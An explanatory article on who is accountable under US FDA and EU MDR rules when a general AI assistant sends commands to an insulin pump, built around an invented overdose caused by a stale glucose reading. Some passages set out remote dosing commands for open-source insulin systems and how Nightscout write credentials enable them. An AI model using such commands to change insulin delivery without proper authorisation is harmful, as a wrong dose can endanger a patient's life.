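# Who is accountable when a general AI assistant commands regulated medical devices

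## How a general AI assistant comes to command a medical device

A medical device is a product that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. Examples include insulin pumps, glucose sensors, ventilators and a good deal of software. For all but the lower-risk products, a company in the United States or the European Union needs an outside assessment before it may sell a device, and it remains responsible for the device afterwards. General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude were developed outside this system. They run on foundation models, which are large models that are not trained for a single task, and they can now operate other software as well as answer questions. When that software belongs to a pump or a ventilator, an assistant that no regulator has assessed for medical use can command a device that has passed its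 assessment. It is then not obvious who is accountable for the treatment, because the command passes through several companies' products before it reaches the patient.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a woman with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, wears a pump from company D and a glucose sensor from company E. Both devices are certified, meaning they passed the assessment that device law requires. The assistant on her phone comes from company A, which rents the underlying model from company B. The assistant reaches the pump and the sensor through a connector, a small piece of software that company C wrote. At bedtime she asks the assistant to keep her glucose steady overnight.

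This has worked for weeks. But B has just updated its model, and tonight the assistant treats an outdated glucose value as current. It prepares an order for 6 units of insulin when she needs 2. She taps "approve" on her phone, and the pump delivers the dose. If one unit lowers her glucose by about 50 mg/dl, which is typical for an adult, the 4 extra units will lower it by an additional 200 mg/dl. A healthy level is around 100, so she is in danger of losing consciousness in her sleep.

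### From a sentence to a dose

Her request reaches the model as text, along with standing instructions and a list of the tools the assistant may use, both added by A's software. The model then plans the steps: read the sensor, look up how much insulin is still active, calculate a correction, and send it. Such planning is part of what separates an agent from a chatbot. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a system as an agent if it worked in steps that built on one another, called outside tools, kept a memory between steps or divided the work among several roles. They did not count a general model that was simply asked a medical question. They judged the design of the whole system rather than the abilities of the model inside it, a distinction that matters here because A designed the system around B's model.

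The model cannot control the pump directly. It can only output a tool call, which names a tool and specifies its settings in a fixed format, in this case a single dose of 6 units. A's program reads the call and passes it to C's connector. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI applications and other software. Under MCP, a connector offers the assistant "resources", which it can read, and "tools", which it can invoke. The messages use JSON-RPC, a standard format for requesting that another program run a function.

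MCP defines the format of these messages but not their medical meaning. Gerlach and Fischer (2026) make this point about connecting hospital equipment in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*. The protocol has no rule that limits how old a glucose reading may be or stops a medical tool from acting. Such rules exist only if somebody writes them into the connector or the software around it.

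C's connector then translates the call into a form the device accepts. In an operating theatre or intensive care unit, that may be Service-Oriented Device Connectivity (SDC), a family of standards under which a device publishes its current state and the operations it allows. A pump at home is more likely to receive commands over Bluetooth or through an online account. Finally, the pump's software compares the command with built-in limits, such as a maximum single dose, and runs the motor. Six units is an ordinary dose for many adults, so no limit blocks it in the example.

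A stricter connector might have caught the invented order. Gerlach and Fischer built one for simulated hospital devices. An agent can use it to propose, for example, that a ventilator supply 45% oxygen. The connector checks that the figure is within the permitted range of 21 to 100%, that the request names the right device and that the data behind it are fresh. It then returns a verdict without changing the ventilator's settings. Even human approval triggers no action in this prototype, and the connector repeats its checks before recording an approval so that nobody can approve a proposal based on stale data. A freshness check like that would have caught the invented order, but MCP did not require C to write one.

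The overdose alone is also not enough to locate the fault. E's sensor may have lost its connection. C's connector may have passed on the last stored value without its age. Or the connector may have included the age, and B's new model may have ignored it, unlike the old one.

### The basics of device regulation

As far as the example goes, only D and E sold their products under device law. Whether that law applies depends on the product's intended use (in Europe, its "intended purpose"), which is what the manufacturer claims the product is for in its label, instructions and advertising. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system for a medical purpose counts as a medical device in effectively every jurisdiction. A general assistant whose seller makes no medical claim ordinarily falls outside device law,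 even if some users put it to medical use every day. MedTech Dive reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not currently regulate commercial chatbots.

Requirements for products regulated as medical devices rise with the risk. The United States has three risk classes, I to III, and the European Union has four, I, IIa, IIb and III. The FDA is the central US authority. Most AI devices have reached the market through its 510(k) route for moderate risk, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The European Union has no counterpart to the FDA for devices. Devices above the lowest class are certified by notified bodies, which are independent organisations designated by national authorities.

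Each certified device has a legal manufacturer, which may not be the company that physically builds it. The legal manufacturer is responsible for the device's design and assessment, for monitoring its performance after sale and for reporting incidents. This arrangement suits a product with one maker and one purpose. Freyer and colleagues call the present frameworks device-centric and argue that they are not enough for systems that coordinate several devices and AI components, because the behaviour of these systems depends on how the parts work together.

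### Answering, paying and deserving blame

"Responsible" can mean three things in a case like this. Accountability means having to keep records, explain what happened, report it and put it right. A manufacturer owes this to the regulator even if no one has been harmed. Legal liability means having to pay once harm has occurred, and courts or settlements decide it. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which depends on what a person knew and could have done.

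One of them can easily apply to a party when the others don't. D may have to investigate and report the overdose even though its pump worked exactly as designed. If C is a volunteer who gave the connector away, C may deserve some blame for dropping the age of a reading but have no duty to report to a regulator. The patient gave the last human consent, but the screen may have left out the one fact she needed.

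In October 2026 groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, which in her experience is "not always happening", and that healthcare institutions should vet the tools and use them responsibly. Both views assume that the vendor sold the tool for medical work, which A did not do.

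### Authorised devices in late 2026

Very few certified medical devices use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and underlies general assistants. The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). That month, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI devices. In Europe, Freyer and colleagues had found two approved devices that use large language models as of May 2025, one in the European Union and one in the United Kingdom. There may be more by now.

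A certified device can also be based on a foundation model even if the device does not generate content. Hall (2026) reported in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that in September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software derived from such a model. The software helps to detect and locate lung nodules and other abnormalities, which much older image software also does.

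Several generative products are going through the FDA's regulatory process. The agency has given some of them "breakthrough designation", which brings closer contact with the agency and faster review but no permission to sell. RecovryAI received it in March 2026 for an app that patients use themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in late November, for software that drafts radiology reports. Limbic's Unpacked, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent, is already on the American market without authorisation, under an FDA pilot called TEMPO. The pilot exempts companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use, and the consultancy Innolitics expects those data to support a regular application later.

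The FDA has not yet set its own policy. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to assess generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper had drawn hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). One idea in the discussion paper is that companies in B's position could voluntarily file confidential information about a foundation model with the FDA, which would use it when reviewing devices that other companies build on that model.

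These products interpret images, draft reports or talk to patients. None of them drives a pump.

### Reading data and sending commands

Patients have meanwhile connected general assistants to their own equipment. Many of the connections run through Nightscout, an open-source program that gathers a person's glucose and insulin data on a server the person controls. *nightscout-mcp*, a connector that oliver-virt published for anyone to run, lets Claude read the latest glucose value and its age, the insulin still active and the state of the pump. It has no tool that changes anything. The developer also left out a suggested dose that Nightscout calculates, reasoning that passing it on would turn a display of data into a treatment suggestion, which regulators treat differently. The developer warns that readings can be stale and that a model can misread them, which is the failure in the invented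 example.

A second connector, adminpb's *Nightscout MCP*, also gives assistants glucose, treatment and profile data. GlycemicGPT, an open-source program with an AI chat function, reads some Tandem insulin pumps directly over Bluetooth, but it "does not control your pump", according to its announcement in *Show HN*. Device makers are also adding AI to glucose data. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom put a generative AI feature into its over-the-counter sensors in 2024 and held that its wellness recommendations needed no submission to the FDA. In August, Washenko (2026) reported in *Abbott partners with Google Health for AI-powered glucose monitoring* that Abbott, another sensor maker, has a partnership with Google Health for AI-powered monitoring.

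TuneMyBG, an Android app at £4.49 a month, comes closer to treatment. It packages a patient's Nightscout data with ready-made prompts, which the patient pastes into any chatbot to get a verdict on each of 23 settings of an insulin system. Diabettech's *The world’s first digital endocrinologist, and why you should keep your money* tested the procedure on its author's own data with eleven models, up to fifty times each. The models quoted the data accurately, but their recommendations differed. Gemini 3.6 Flash recommended a lower limit on active insulin in 49 of 50 conversations, most often 7 units but also 6, 4 and once 15. Four other models never recommended changing the limit.

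Part of the problem was that the package the app passed on left out the steady background insulin that his pump delivers, so it showed about 20 units a day when the true figure was closer to 36. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted the lower number in 49 conversations, while Claude Opus 5 corrected it in every answer that the app accepted. Diabettech concludes that TuneMyBG is itself a medical device under European law, despite its disclaimer, because its developer markets it for adjusting treatment. The author leaves the final classification to the developer and the regulator.

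In all these cases the assistant only reads data or, at most, gives advice that a person carries out by hand. There is no documented case of a general assistant sending a treatment command to a device that a patient was using. However, the open-source systems that some patients use to automate their insulin do provide routes for such a command. One of them, AndroidAPS, accepts commands by text message, according to its *Remote control of AAPS*. The message "BOLUS 1.2" requests 1.2 units of insulin. According to its *SMS Commands*, the system then requires an authenticator-app code and a PIN, and by default it refuses a remote dose within 15 minutes of the last one.

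iAPS, a similar system, takes orders through Nightscout. A user who adds an entry of the type "announcement", marks it as remote and writes "bolus:0.5" in the notes has ordered half a unit of insulin. iAPS also adjusts insulin delivery when somebody enters carbohydrates in Nightscout, so a food diary can change a dose. The catalogue page for oliver-virt's connector lists another one that offers "treatment logging", which means writing to Nightscout. A patient who joined that connector to an account that iAPS follows might hand an assistant some control over insulin without installing anything that looks like a remote control.

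The assistant's access then depends largely on which credential the user gives the connector. The iAPS instructions for remote entries call for Nightscout's API secret, which gives write access to the account. oliver-virt tells users to keep that secret out of the connector and create a read-only token instead.

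## When commanding software counts as a device accessory in the United States

The FDA treats a connector that only reads a pump's data as a different kind of product from one that can also send the pump commands, though the two may differ by a single credential or a few lines of code. Under the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays a device's data is not a medical device, as long as it does not control or alter the connected device. The agency's examples of software it regulates include apps that control insulin delivery by sending signals to a pump. The agency assesses each function separately, and it makes no difference whether the function runs on a phone, a laptop or a remote server.

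Software that commands a device usually comes under the law as an accessory. Congress defined a medical device to include "any component, part, or accessory", so an accessory is itself a device, and its maker has a device manufacturer's duties. In the invented overdose, company A (the assistant) and company C (the connector) may have made a medical device even though they sold nothing as one.

### The accessory test

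The FDA explains its test for accessories in *Medical Device Accessories* (2017), a guidance document that isn't binding but shows how the agency reads the statute. The guidance uses "parent device" to mean the device that an accessory helps.

The first part of the test is whether the product's maker intends it for use with a parent device. The evidence is generally the product's own labelling and advertising, not the parent device's. Naming a type of device is enough, and a product described as "optional" can still meet this part. If C describes its connector as a way to send doses to insulin pumps, the connector meets it. A's assistant does not meet it merely because the pump's manual mentions the assistant.

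The product must also support, supplement or augment the parent device. A product supports the parent device by helping it serve its existing purpose. The FDA's examples are a tool that opens a path through tissue for a nerve stimulator's leads, and a stand that holds an infusion pump's fluids at the right height. The stand is an accessory even though the pump would work without it.

A product supplements a device if it adds a new function or a new way of using the device "without changing the intended use". For example, a hospital monitor is intended to display several vital signs, and a pulse oximeter supplements it by adding a reading of oxygen in the blood. A product augments a device by helping it work more safely, effectively, quickly or conveniently. A guidewire makes a bone-cutting instrument more precise, for instance, and a program with colour and contrast filters improves the raw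 images from a scanner. The FDA admits that the differences between the verbs are subtle, and a product needs to fit only one of them. Software that lets a patient order a dose by speaking to her phone would probably supplement the pump, and arguably augment it as well.

The FDA does not normally count a phone as an accessory if it serves as a general platform for apps, even if some of those apps are medical devices. It treats an ordinary computer monitor that happens to display medical data the same way. Either would become an accessory if its maker specifically intended it for use with a medical device. The same reasoning covers batteries, USB cables and computer mice. There is an obvious argument for extending it to a general assistant, since an assistant too will work with almost anything users connect to it. But the comparison is imperfect, because an assistant may decide for itself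 which command to send and how large the dose should be, while a phone runs the pump app its owner installed.

Software that only analyses a device's data is not an accessory. A program that interprets blood pressure readings, for example, does not help the cuff take them. But such a program can still be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA may therefore regulate software even if its maker avoids the accessory label by leaving out the command function.

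### Software that gives the pump a new purpose

All three verbs refer to the parent device's existing intended use, so software that changes the pump's intended use does not seem to be an accessory. It would still be regulated, because software offered for choosing insulin doses is intended to treat disease, which makes it a device even without the pump.

The FDA interprets "supplement" fairly broadly. Its guidance includes the example of a new balloon catheter that lets surgeons place an approved heart valve in narrower arteries. The FDA says the catheter doesn't change the valve's intended use, even though it makes the treatment available to more patients, many of them women.

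Suppose company D's pump is intended to deliver the doses its wearer sets. If the wearer says "give me two units" and an assistant relays the order, the assistant has added a new way of using the pump. If she instead asks it to keep her glucose steady overnight, the assistant chooses the doses and the pump becomes the last part of an automatic treatment. That looks like a new intended use, unless D's certification already provides for outside control, as the FDA's special rules for pumps and controllers allow. The same assistant and connector could therefore be an accessory for the first request but more than an accessory for the second.

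The FDA has not clearly defined when commanding software counts as an accessory. In its 2022 software policy, the agency defines "controlling" a connected device to include controlling its intended use, then refers makers of such software to the accessory guidance. It may well call the overnight controller an accessory anyway. The label affects how the product gets to market, but the maker is accountable for a device either way.

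### Classification by the accessory's own risk

The FDA often used to put an accessory in the same risk class as its parent device, for example by clearing the two under the same classification or by approving the accessory as part of a class III device. Congress changed the rule on 18 August 2017. The FDA must now classify an accessory by its own risks when used as intended and by the controls needed to make it reasonably safe and effective, "notwithstanding the classification of any other device" it works with. An accessory to a class III device can therefore be in class I or II.

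The FDA considers both an accessory's effect on the parent device and the accessory's own risks. For a pump stand, both are small. An assistant that sets doses affects most of what makes a pump dangerous, since a wrong order makes a working pump deliver a wrong dose. The assistant also adds risks of its own, such as treating an old reading as current. So the 2017 change, which helps makers of simple accessories, probably does little for the maker of such an assistant.

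The same law added section 513(f)(6) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets companies ask for an accessory to be classed differently from its parent device. For a new type of accessory, the company includes the request in the parent device's submission, and the FDA decides both together. For an accessory already lawfully on sale, the company can file a separate request, which the FDA must answer within 85 days. Either way, the company proposes class I or II and, for class II, drafts any special safety requirements the product needs.

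This arrangement suits D better than C. If D's pump is already on the market, C has no pump submission to attach a request to. The FDA's *Medical Device Accessories* page directs companies in that position to the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices with no comparable product on sale. C would have to pay a fee and supply performance data, including evidence that its connector is compatible with the pump. The agency has 120 days to decide. If it declines, the connector stays in class III, and C cannot sell it without the full approval required for the riskiest devices.

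Once a product is a device, its maker must generally register with the FDA, list the product, run a quality system, follow the labelling rules and report serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Most class II devices also need 510(k) clearance. The accessory needs a unique device identifier unless an exception applies. These duties belong to the accessory's manufacturer, and D does not take them over just because its pump receives the commands.

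### Exclusions for decision support and wellness

A company might try to avoid these duties by citing the exclusion for clinical decision support, which Congress created in 2016 for some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on the exclusion argued that the agency imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a version with a minor correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the corrected version.

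Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires such signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not mainly rely on the software.

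The bedtime order in the invented example fails all four. The FDA treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose sensor as a pattern, although it counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information. Sending an order to a pump goes beyond displaying, analysing or printing information. The user is a patient, and a dose of 6 units is a specific treatment directive, not a set of options. The decision is also urgent, and the FDA holds that people under time pressure are more likely to follow an automated suggestion without checking it.

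None of the FDA's examples covers software that commands a device, so this conclusion comes from the conditions themselves. A close example is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrates, glucose and planned exercise, which the agency lists as a device. That software only displays the dose, and the patient still has to deliver it. Software that delivers the dose has an even weaker case for not counting as a device. The patient's tap on "approve" does not turn the command into decision support, because the patient is not a health care professional.

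Under the January revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements merely because software recommends a single option, provided only that option is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet the other criteria for the exclusion, which rules out the bedtime order. If a hospital assistant read a patient's daily blood tests and offered a doctor several choices of intravenous fluid, with its reasons, that function could fall under the exclusion. If the assistant then started the infusion itself, the command would be a separate function, which the FDA can regulate without regulating the rest of the product. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page also confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

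The FDA's policy on general wellness products, updated the same day in January, also fits poorly. It can now cover some products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen, the National Law Review reports. But the product must not be invasive, implanted or a risk to the user's safety, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The policy might cover an assistant feature that displays glucose trends from a non-invasive wearable, but insulin delivery carries an obvious safety risk.

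### Four versions of the assistant

Neither exclusion protects commanding software, and someone has to be its manufacturer. The FDA's 2022 policy defines the manufacturer to include anyone who writes the specifications for a medical app, designs it, labels it or assembles it from other companies' software. A contractor who only codes to someone else's specifications is not the manufacturer. App stores that only distribute apps and phone makers that only sell phones are not manufacturers either, as the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* page repeats. The policy also leaves out providers of general tools such as cloud hosting and software development kits. Company B, which rents out the underlying model, looks most like one of these providers as long as it offers the model for general use.

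Under the current regulation, the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, evidence of a company's intent can include how it designed the product and the circumstances in which it distributes it, as well as its claims. Whether the assistant counts as an accessory depends on how it and the pump came to be connected.

Suppose A makes no medical claims and the patient writes the connector herself. A is in much the same position as the phone maker, and its general advertising is the main evidence in its favour. The patient's connector controls an infusion pump, and a tool named "deliver bolus" can hardly have another purpose, so its function makes it the kind of software the FDA regulates. But she has not sold it or given it to anyone. The FDA exempts doctors who build an app solely for their own practice, and people who build one for research, teaching or analysis without distributing it commercially.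 It names no exemption for a patient who builds one for herself. Most likely, the FDA would have no manufacturer to pursue except D, which is responsible only for the pump. If the patient published the code, her instructions to other users would become evidence of what it is for, and her position would be closer to C's.

In another version, C writes a pump connector and A lists it in the directory where users find connectors. C is the manufacturer of an accessory, and the description in the listing is probably enough to show it. A could defend its directory as an app store, but that defence does not cover the assistant. An app store has no part in the treatment after the download, while A's assistant reads the glucose value, works out the dose and calls the connector. The evidence about A would include how it presents the listing, whether it tests or recommends the connector, and whether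 it built anything into the assistant specifically for insulin. A bare listing among thousands would show little, but a "manage your diabetes" page that featured the connector would come close to a claim by A itself.

If D supplies the connector for its own pump, D is the manufacturer of both. It can include the connector in the pump's next submission and request a separate class for it. D sets the connector's intended use through its own labelling, so it could limit that use to reading data or to doses that the patient enters herself. If D advertises that the pump "works with" A's assistant, this would not ordinarily make the assistant an accessory, because the FDA looks first at the assistant's labelling and promotion. A joint advertising campaign would be different, since A would then be making the claim too. Without a joint campaign, D has a certified route into its pump, and A may still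 have no device duties for the software that picks the dose.

The clearest case is an assistant that A advertises for managing insulin. The advertisement makes A the manufacturer, even if C wrote the connector and B trained the model, because the FDA's definition includes a company that assembles off-the-shelf software and markets the result for a medical function. B could remain a supplier. Under the regulation, a seller that intends a product for uses its supplier did not intend must provide labelling for those uses. A disclaimer of medical use in A's terms of service would have to be weighed against A's advertising.

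Software makers who are unsure which requirements apply can ask the FDA in writing. The agency generally replies within 60 days by confidential letter, so the answer does not help other companies work out which requirements apply to them.

### Whether a general product can escape

In all these versions except the advertised assistant, A has a good argument that it makes no medical device, even though the assistant may be equally capable in every version. This is the main complaint against intended use as a test, because a company can build a product able to run an insulin pump, say nothing about pumps and leave users to make the connection. In the FDA's own example, an app that switches on a small lamp is not a medical device if its maker offers it for general lighting, but the same app is one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients. The test is sensible for lamps, because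 the FDA doesn't need to review every torch, but a mistake by an assistant with access to a pump can put someone in hospital.

Regulators need not accept a company's own account of what its product is for. In the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, the FDA rejected the argument that only promotional claims count as evidence of intended use. It quoted four Supreme Court justices, who observed in 2000 that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". It also cited a 1976 House of Representatives report that allowed the government to consider how people use a product when deciding whether it is a device. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists other evidence the agency may use, such as internal company documents, consumers' intent and claims a company never made in public.

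The eCFR text also allows the FDA to infer intent when a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it does not advertise. An exception covers products that are already authorised, or exempt from 510(k) notification, when the company's only link to the new use is knowing that health care providers prescribe or use the product that way. A's assistant is not such a product, and the person giving it orders is a patient, so A could not rely on the exception if its records showed thousands of people dosing insulin through the assistant. Even D might not be fully protected if it knew that patients were controlling its pump this way, because the exception mentions providers and not patients.

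That gives the FDA broad discretion on paper, but it is less certain whether the agency could use all of it against a general assistant. The four justices dissented, and the majority left the question open. The law firm Sidley, in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021), called the test "potentially standardless" because it rests on whatever evidence the agency considers relevant. Makers of phones and spreadsheets also know that some customers use their products for medical purposes. If that knowledge were enough, many ordinary products would become medical devices.

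Evidence that A did something specific to pumps, such as building an insulin-dosing feature, partnering with D or promoting a connector, would be more persuasive. Safety features could also count as evidence of intent. Suppose A added a check that rejects glucose readings more than ten minutes old before the assistant sends an insulin order. The check would make the assistant safer, but the FDA could cite it as a part of the design that shows A expected and meant to support insulin dosing. A company that blocked pump commands altogether would avoid this problem, but one that allowed them without precautions would leave less evidence of intent than a careful competitor.

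In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests judging generative functions by how directive or autonomous they are and by the consequences of a wrong output, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). An assistant that doses insulin would rank high on both scales. But the scales measure how risky a medical device is, and A maintains that it does not make a medical device.

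## European rules on software that drives a device

The European Union applies two laws to software that commands a pump. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, determines who must have a device assessed and who remains responsible for it. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI systems, including those in medical devices. The MDR applies now, but the Union has postponed the AI Act's main requirements for medical devices to August 2028.

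Both laws, like the FDA's rules, depend on what a company intends its product for. Company A, whose assistant ordered the overdose in the invented example, can therefore argue in Europe too that it never made a medical device. The argument is somewhat stronger there because fewer kinds of evidence count against A. If the argument fails, the software will be in one of the two highest risk classes.

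### Evidence of intended purpose

Under the MDR, a device's intended purpose is the use its manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation. A page on A's website advertising the assistant for controlling a pump would fit this definition. A's records showing that thousands of patients dose insulin through the assistant would not, although the FDA could cite them.

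Being dangerous doesn't make software a medical device either. The *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) treats the risk of harm as irrelevant to whether software is a device, although risk matters a great deal to the device's class. The guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of representatives of the member states, and isn't binding. The manufacturer, which here would be A, makes the first assessment of whether its software is a device. According to the Finnish regulator Fimea, that assessment almost always depends on the individual case.

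A could not avoid device law by arguing that its software only sends messages and that the pump delivers the insulin. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar argument in its 2017 *Snitem* judgment, which concerned Philips software for intensive care and anaesthesia. One function used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that the software was a medical device for that function, even though it did not act directly in or on the body. Functions without a medical purpose were not covered. The judgment interpreted the directive that preceded the MDR, but lawyers and researchers still rely on it, as Khan and Saeed (2026) do in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

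Europe also has no equivalent of the American exclusion for some clinical decision support software. Freyer and colleagues report that decision support software for intensive care is a medical device under the MDR, usually in class IIa or above. A company that sold European hospitals an AI assistant to suggest intravenous fluids to doctors would therefore be selling a medical device.

### The European definition of an accessory

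Under the MDR, an accessory is a product that is not itself a medical device but that its manufacturer intends for use with "one or several particular medical device(s)". It must either specifically enable the device to serve its intended purpose or specifically and directly assist the device's medical function in terms of that purpose. The FDA's test is looser because it also accepts a product that gives a device a new function, or one intended for a type of device rather than a particular device.

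If company C advertises its connector for company D's pump, the connector probably meets the European definition of an accessory, but a connector advertised for "any device with an online account" probably does not. The definition is less clear about a connector advertised for "insulin pumps" in general, because that description names no particular product. If the connector is an accessory, C has a manufacturer's duties, because the MDR's term "device" includes accessories.

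The Coordination Group treats software that only operates a device as an accessory or as part of the device. Software with its own medical purpose is "medical device software", even if it also drives a pump. One of the group's examples is software that measures and transmits glucose levels, calculates the insulin dose and drives the pump to deliver it. A connector that passes on the patient's order for 2 units would therefore be an accessory at most, while an assistant that its seller offers for keeping glucose steady overnight would be medical device software.

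D might forbid the connection. The British guidance *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)* covers a nearly identical case under the earlier directive. In that case, a company sells software that sends insulin doses over Bluetooth to any compatible pump, but the pump's manufacturer permits Bluetooth commands only from its own software. The guidance puts the outside software in the same risk class as the pump. So C could not avoid device law by ignoring D's instructions.

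The same guidance requires that the software's manufacturer intend to influence the device, so accidental influence doesn't count. This helps A if A sells a general assistant and a patient finds a way to connect it to her pump.

### The risk class of the commanding software

Under Rule 12 in Annex VIII of the MDR, a powered device that gives medicines is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it does so in a potentially hazardous way. An insulin pump is in class IIb because too much insulin can kill.

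C's connector is then in the same class as the pump, class IIb. Annex VIII normally classifies accessories separately from the devices they support, much as American law now does, but software that drives a device or influences its use "shall fall within the same class as the device". This would be true even if the connector were a few hundred lines of code that only translated messages, and C would need a certificate from a notified body to sell it.

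If the software also chooses the dose, it has a medical purpose of its own, and the Coordination Group classifies it by that purpose. Its class can't be lower than the pump's, so IIb is the minimum. Rule 11, which covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, may raise it. Software under that rule is normally class IIa, but it is IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and III if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

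Rule 11 seems to be written for cases where a person makes the decision, while A's assistant decides on a dose and sends the order itself. This difference probably doesn't matter, because the Coordination Group reads the phrase about providing information as describing how all medical device software works. The Group then considers the reasonably likely consequences of wrong information. In the invented example, the assistant orders 4 units too many for a woman who is going to sleep. Severe low blood glucose can be fatal, which points to class III. A manufacturer might argue for class IIb if alarms and strict dose limits made such an outcome very unlikely.

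Rule 22 applies more clearly if the assistant controls her glucose all night. It places a powered treatment device in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. The MDR treats software as a powered device. An assistant that reads the sensor, works out a dose and sends it without asking her would be a closed-loop system. Where several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class, so this version of the assistant belongs in class III regardless of its class under Rule 11.

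Two features of the example complicate its classification. First, the patient taps "approve" before the pump delivers the dose, so the loop is not fully automatic. But if she cannot check the figure, the sensor reading and the assistant's calculation still largely determine her treatment. Second, the sensor and the pump are separate products from different companies, and Rule 22 requires an "integrated or incorporated" diagnostic function. The Coordination Group nevertheless gives software that measures glucose and drives a pump as an example of a closed-loop system. In April 2026 the group also revised its general classification guidance, but the changes to the parts on Rules 12 and 22 were mainly clarifications, according to NSF's *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026).

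The software can therefore be in a higher class than the hardware it controls. The Coordination Group's example is software that analyses images for melanoma and controls a laser scanner. The scanner is in class IIa and the software is in class III, because it is used to diagnose cancer.

A general assistant would be harder to classify because its class would depend on which devices it was meant to command and for what purpose. If A offered it for any medical device, the most dangerous use would determine the class of the whole product. A would also have to give a notified body evidence for each medical claim. The Coordination Group expects the intended purpose to describe all the software's medical functions unambiguously, so "finds whatever equipment is connected and uses it as needed" would not pass.

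### Responsibility for the combination

Certifying each part does not by itself make anyone accountable for how the parts work together. Article 22 of the European Union's MDR partly fills this gap for companies that sell devices as a set. The set can be a "procedure pack", whose parts are packaged together, or a "system", whose parts are meant to be connected or combined for a particular medical purpose, whether or not they are packaged together.

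Suppose a company sells company D's pump and company E's sensor as a system. If both devices are certified and their manufacturers' instructions allow the combination, the company does not need to have the set certified. Instead, it signs a statement that it checked the devices' compatibility according to those instructions, gave users the relevant information and had suitable internal checks. If a device in the set has no CE marking, or if the combination does not suit the devices' original purposes, the set becomes a device in its own right, and the company has a manufacturer's duties for all of it.

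If A advertised its assistant together with the pump and sensor as an overnight insulin system, Article 22 would clearly put A in the second position, because the assistant is the uncertified device in the set. But Article 22 applies to someone who combines products in order to put them on the market. In the invented example, nobody sold the combination. The patient owns the pump and sensor, and the assistant uses them when she makes her request. If an assistant found the devices for itself, nobody would have chosen the combination in advance or checked it for compatibility. The assistant can't sign the statement, and A would say that it never put a system on the market.

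Under Annex I of the MDR, if the device manufacturer, D, intends its pump for use with other devices or equipment, the whole combination must be safe, including the connection. The pump must work reliably with the other products, and D's instructions must identify the equipment that is safe to connect or state any known restrictions. D can meet these requirements by testing a few named controllers. It can hardly test every assistant that might later discover the pump, and it does not have to if it does not intend the pump to work with them.

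A manufacturer's risk analysis must include reasonably foreseeable misuse, so once patients are known to connect assistants to pumps, D should consider what happens when they do. A, whose assistant sends the commands, has no such duty under the MDR as long as the assistant is not a device.

### When someone else takes on the manufacturer's duties

Under Article 16, another person or company takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities if they change the intended purpose of a device already on the market or modify it in a way that may affect its compliance. Selling a device under one's own name usually has the same effect. People who assemble or adapt a device for an individual patient without changing its purpose are exempt.

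D intends its pump to deliver doses that the wearer sets. If A tells customers that the pump can regulate their glucose automatically through the assistant, A gives the pump a new purpose and could take on D's duties for the pump, in addition to A's duties for its own software. The case for giving A those added duties is weaker if A says nothing about pumps. An order for 6 units uses a function D built into the pump and doesn't modify the pump. The assistant may well have used the pump for something D never intended, but using a device in a new way is different from offering it to others for a new purpose. Article 16 was written for people and companies that make such changes deliberately. It has no provision for software that makes them while carrying out a request.

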